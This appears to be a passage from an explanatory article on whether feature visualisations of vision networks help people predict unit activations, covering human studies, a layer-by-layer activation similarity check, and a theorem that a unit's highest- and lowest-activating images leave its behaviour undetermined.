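People were most confident about DINOv2, the network on which they clicked least accurately and agreed least. This is a good reason not to treat ratings of clarity as evidence of understanding. The clicking scores and the two measures of description ranked the networks similarly, but the comparison covers only six networks, so it at most suggests that recognition and prediction can be correlated when the explanation includes real examples.

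The networks whose features were active in small, well-defined regions were the easiest to interpret. The rank correlation between this property and the clicking score was 0.91. A feature spread over half the image gives a viewer little to point at, even when the picture is good.

There is no perfect reference for scoring the clicks, so Colin and colleagues compared them with a heatmap from RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. The networks ranked in broadly the same order when the heatmaps came from a different method.

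Every participant saw the MACO image together with the photographs and heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether the MACO image made their clicks more accurate.

### Newer methods against photographs

None of these methods has been shown to beat photographs on a prediction task, and the studies of 2025 and 2026 leave the question open. Görgün and colleagues tested prediction but had no group that saw photographs. Colin and colleagues never separated the visualisations from the photographs. In Zhou and colleagues' pilot study, the raters who preferred EnergyDPS only described and scored its images. The earlier study of MACO also had no photographs.

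In Hamblin and colleagues' experiment, feature accentuation led by only 2.5 percentage points, on targets chosen to be unlike the top photograph. The method starts from a real image, so the result is better evidence for adding something to a photograph than for building a picture from noise.

VITAL would be a good candidate for the missing test because its photographs are already available. Before attempting the covering task, one group could see VITAL's picture of an inner unit, a second could see the patches VITAL used to make it, and a third could see nothing. If people did as well with the patches as with the picture, the two to three minutes of computation would not have improved their predictions.

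Fel and colleagues recommend using visualisations alongside other explanations, a more modest aim than replacing photographs. The 2021 study tested a version of this, and people did no better with five photographs and four synthetic images than with photographs alone. The synthetic images came from the Fourier method, so MACO or VITAL images might give a different result.

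## Whether the images show how a network handles ordinary inputs

In most of the tests with people, photographs helped at least as much as synthetic images, possibly because a network processes the two differently. Geirhos and colleagues, who built the classifier with the misleading donut, looked for such a difference in an unaltered network. They also proved that knowing which image activates a unit most guarantees very little about how the unit responds to other images.

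### Comparing activations layer by layer

Two photographs of cats usually share features such as paws and fur, so they should activate some of the same neurons on the way to the "cat" output. A picture that explains how the network recognises cats should activate those neurons too. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 as follows:

1. Pick ten ImageNet classes at random and make ten images of each with Olah and colleagues' Fourier method.
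2. Collect photographs of these classes that the network classifies correctly.
3. Run everything through the network and record the activations in each layer.
4. In each layer, compute the average correlation between two photographs of the same class (s), between two photographs of different classes (d), and between a visualisation and a photograph of its class (v).
5. Put the result on a common scale:

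score = (v − d) / (s − d)

The score is 1 when the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 when it resembles them no more than photographs of unrelated classes do. For example, if s were 0.30, d 0.10 and v 0.12, the score would be 0.1.

The correlation is Spearman's, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size, so activating the right neurons unusually strongly does not lower a visualisation's score. Two other measures of similarity gave the same overall result. The test used only ten classes and a sample of the possible pairs because a full comparison across ImageNet would have taken about 1,800 years.

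In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0. The activations from a picture made for "cat" were about as different from those for cat photographs as the activations from photographs of pizzas or airplanes were. The score rose in the last third, but the rise is less informative because the last layers feed directly into the output that the search maximises.

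Geirhos and colleagues would accept unusual colours and edges in a visualisation, so they wouldn't object to low scores in the earliest layers. But scores were also low in later layers, which Olah and colleagues describe as responding to parts of objects.

The score is less precise for any single layer. When s and d are nearly equal, the formula divides by a very small number, so a slight error in v changes the score a lot. The researchers left out layers where s and d differed by less than 0.01 and smoothed the curve across neighbouring layers. They also warn that other networks might give different results.

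### What passing or failing means

Geirhos and colleagues think the images must pass this check. If a picture activates the "cat" output through different intermediate steps from those used for photographs of cats, it can't show how the network recognises cats in photographs.

A reviewer asked whether the visualisations might fail because they are unlike the training images. The researchers recalculated s and d with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for classifiers, and NINCO contains only objects outside those classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class still resembled one another more than the visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. A moderate change in the kind of photograph therefore can't explain the failure. But both collections contain only photographs, so the control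 doesn't show how a line drawing of a cat would score. A drawing might also fail and still show clearly which features matter.

The check also compares all the activations in a layer, including any that don't affect the class. Suppose a layer has one channel each for whiskers, fur, sofas and carpets, and a photograph of a cat gives the activations 1, 4, 3 and 2. If the "cat" unit uses only the whiskers, the most faithful picture might show only whiskers and give 9, 0, 0 and 0. The rank correlation between the two lists is −0.77. A low score is therefore grounds for suspicion, but not proof that a picture is wrong. Weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit, as VITAL does, might make the comparison fairer. Still, even a picture of only whiskers should resemble cats more than pizzas in the layers that detect parts of objects, and the Fourier images mostly failed to do even that.

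Passing the check isn't sufficient either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, even though the cow doesn't affect the unit. For the same reason, the photographs that most strongly activate a unit pass automatically, whatever else they contain.

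Similar activations for a visualisation and a photograph also don't prove that the network relies on the same neurons to classify both. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a paper on methods that identify important parts of an input, tests similarity and reliance separately. It measures how well an altered input preserves the activations in each layer, then intervenes to test what the output depends on. An equivalent test for visualisations would switch off the same neurons for a visualisation and a photograph, and compare how far the class score falls.

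### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Better pictures might pass the check, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that maximisation has a more basic limit. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns an activation. They assume that visualisation works perfectly, so the user receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activation values, and has to predict f(x) for a new image x.

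Someone who knows only the two activations can guess the value halfway between them and never be wrong by more than half the range. According to the main theorem, for many kinds of function, seeing the two images as well can't guarantee a smaller error.

Two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1 show why:

f₁(x) = x¹⁰⁰ and f₂(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰⁰

f₁ and f₂ are both lowest at x = 0, where they equal 0, and highest at x = 1, where they equal 1, so a perfect visualisation of either gives the same information. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is almost 0 and f₂ is almost 1, so the user can't tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by about 0.5 for both functions, and any other guess is wrong by more for one of them.

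If x measures how closely an image resembles an ideal dog, the same image most strongly activates both the unit described by f₁, which responds only to a nearly perfect match, and the unit described by f₂, which responds to anything slightly like a dog.

The proof does the same thing in general. For any function in certain classes, it constructs two others in the same class with the same extreme points and values, but far apart somewhere in between. The results depend on what the user already knows about the function:

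| What the user knows about f | What the extreme points guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It consists of affine pieces, as in a ReLU network | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs grow | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
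| It is convex (curves upwards like a bowl) | The error can still reach a quarter of the range |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | Whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or minimum, but only if the limit is small |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) with several inputs | No reliable prediction in general |
| It is affine with one input | Exact prediction |
| It is constant | Exact prediction |

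The row on affine functions with several inputs may seem surprising, because a weighted sum is simple. The two-pixel unit from earlier computes the total 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 before its ReLU. If each pixel lies between 0 and 1, both this total and x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 are lowest for a black image, at −1, and highest for a white one, at 2. But the two totals differ when only the first pixel is fully bright, at 1 and 0 respectively.

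The limit on the pixels causes the ambiguity in this example. If we instead allow negative pixel values and cap the length of the image vector at 1, as Erhan and colleagues did, the best image is (0.89, 0.45) for the original total and (0.45, 0.89) for the other. The original's highest value is 1.24 and its lowest is −3.24. Half the difference between them, 2.24, is the length of the weight vector, and their midpoint, −1, is the constant. Multiplying the best image by 2.24 gives the weights, 2 and 1, so the extreme points now determine the whole function. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation could help with affine functions. No length limit guarantees this for a deep network.

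### How much this rules out in practice

The theorem proves that a misleading counterpart exists for every unit, but not that training is likely to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open and point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn.

Experiments with people suggest that trained units aren't the worst case. Borowski and colleagues found that synthetic images let people predict activations well above chance across a broad range of layers. Geirhos and colleagues respond that a person can interpret one unit correctly and still misinterpret another with the same extreme points, and can't know in advance which one they are looking at. That is true of all possible functions, but if misleading units were as common as the others in trained networks, people's accuracy would have been close to 50%.

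However, these experiments mostly used photographs from the two ends of a unit's activation range. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy with synthetic images fell close to chance. The theorem is about this kind of prediction, away from the extremes.

If simple functions are easier to predict, units that behave more simply should be easier for people to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with 84 units of InceptionV1. They started activation maximisation from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from step to step, which for a linear unit would be not at all. Units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps were somewhat easier for people to interpret (correlation −0.36, p = 0.001). But the relationship weakened when they included all 512 steps, and a second measure, how far the search strayed from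 a straight line, had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary.

In practice, researchers also have more than two points. Suppose f rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling, and we measure it at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. Between neighbouring points, we guess the average of the two measurements. The guess could still be wrong by 0.5 somewhere, because the function might jump between two points, but the average error is at most 0.05. If we measured only the two ends and guessed 0.5 in between, the average error for x¹⁰⁰ would be about 0.49. A few ordinary examples can therefore be very useful even if they don't reduce the largest possible error.

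The space of possible images has far too many dimensions to sample evenly, so real photographs and several different visualisations help only to the extent that units respond similarly to similar images. Geirhos and colleagues note that their argument also applies to the photographs that activate a unit most, since two functions can share their top five examples and differ on those ranked just below. Their theorem is therefore no reason to prefer photographs to visualisations.

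A unit's behaviour near the visualisation also gives information. At x = 1, for example, f₁ has a slope of 100 and f₂ has a slope of 0, so a small change to the best image would tell them apart. In *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Reinbold and Westermann (2020) use gradients to identify the unit, or mixture of units, that an image was optimised for. They give the example of a striped image that activates a stripe detector and a cross detector equally. Replacing the stripes with crosses would activate the cross detector more, so the striped image is the best one only for the stripe detector. But gradients at the extreme points can't distinguish all functions. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.25 and one that jumps at x = 0.75 are both flat at the two ends.

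### Methods that don't return a maximum

VITAL matches the activations of real images, so the theorem about maxima doesn't directly apply to it. The wider argument still applies, because one typical picture of a class doesn't show what else would activate the unit.

Görgün and colleagues don't include the layer-by-layer check in their main experiments. Their closest evidence is the plot of dog breeds in ResNet50's second-to-last layer, where VITAL's images lay among the photographs. The plot doesn't cover earlier layers, which is where the Fourier images did worst in InceptionV1.

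VITAL would probably do well in the layers it matches, because it optimises something close to what the check measures. A good score there would partly reflect this overlap, so layers that VITAL doesn't match would give a more independent test. Even in the matched layers, a good score isn't certain, because VITAL's loss ignores positions, while the check compares activations position by position. If a channel has the activations (4, 0, 0) for a photograph and (0, 0, 4) for the picture, VITAL's loss for that channel is zero, but the rank correlation is −0.5. Pairs of photographs have the same problem, so the scale allows for some of it.

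EnergyDPS avoids the theorem in a more interesting way. Rearranging the formula that Zhou and colleagues use for their target distribution q gives the activation s in terms of q and the distribution p of natural images:

s(x) = [log(q(x) / p(x)) + log Z] / β.

Anyone who knew both distributions and the two constants could therefore calculate the activation for every natural image, which is far more information than a maximum provides. In the earlier example with three types of image, dividing each type's share under q by its natural share gives values in the ratio 1 : 4 : 64, which corresponds to activations of 0, 1 and 3 when β is ln 4.

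A viewer sees only a handful of samples, though, and can't tell from them how often each kind of image occurs under q, let alone under p. EnergyDPS gives people more varied evidence than an image that maximises activation does, especially when it samples at several activation levels, but it doesn't guarantee that the images show how the network handles ordinary inputs. Zhou and colleagues' main experiments compare activations, image quality and ratings, and don't include the check either. Their images would probably score well on it in the early layers simply because a diffusion model makes them look like photographs.

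*Feature Accentuation* used a version of this check in the comparison of activations described earlier, with Pearson's correlation averaged over the layers. Accentuated photographs passed and ordinary visualisations didn't, but the result depended on the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but lower ones in later layers, and a moderate penalty did best overall. Without a penalty, the images became more like ordinary visualisations.

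This is good evidence that the method doesn't make the network process a photograph in an unnatural way, but weaker evidence that the added details explain the class. The researchers accentuated each photograph towards its own class, so the photographs would have passed the test unchanged. A harder test would be to accentuate a photograph of an iguana towards "school bus" and compare the result with real buses.

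### Exploration rather than confirmation

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. They also ask anyone who proposes a new method to run the check, and ask users to combine visualisations with other methods, including real images. Outside auditors face a further problem, because whoever controls a model can alter its visualisations while leaving its behaviour nearly unchanged.

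Exploring a varied set of pictures improved the hypothesis about what Olah and colleagues' dog unit detects, from a dog's head to fur texture. But the pictures couldn't show that the unit doesn't respond to eyes, or how much fur must be present before it responds.

Confirming the hypothesis requires measurements that could prove it wrong. A researcher could cover the eyes in some photographs and the fur in others, or find smooth objects shaped like a dog's head, and record the activation each time. Each measurement gives the value of f at a new point, and the most useful points are those where competing explanations predict different values. A single measurement at 0.5, for example, is enough to distinguish x¹⁰⁰ from 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰⁰.
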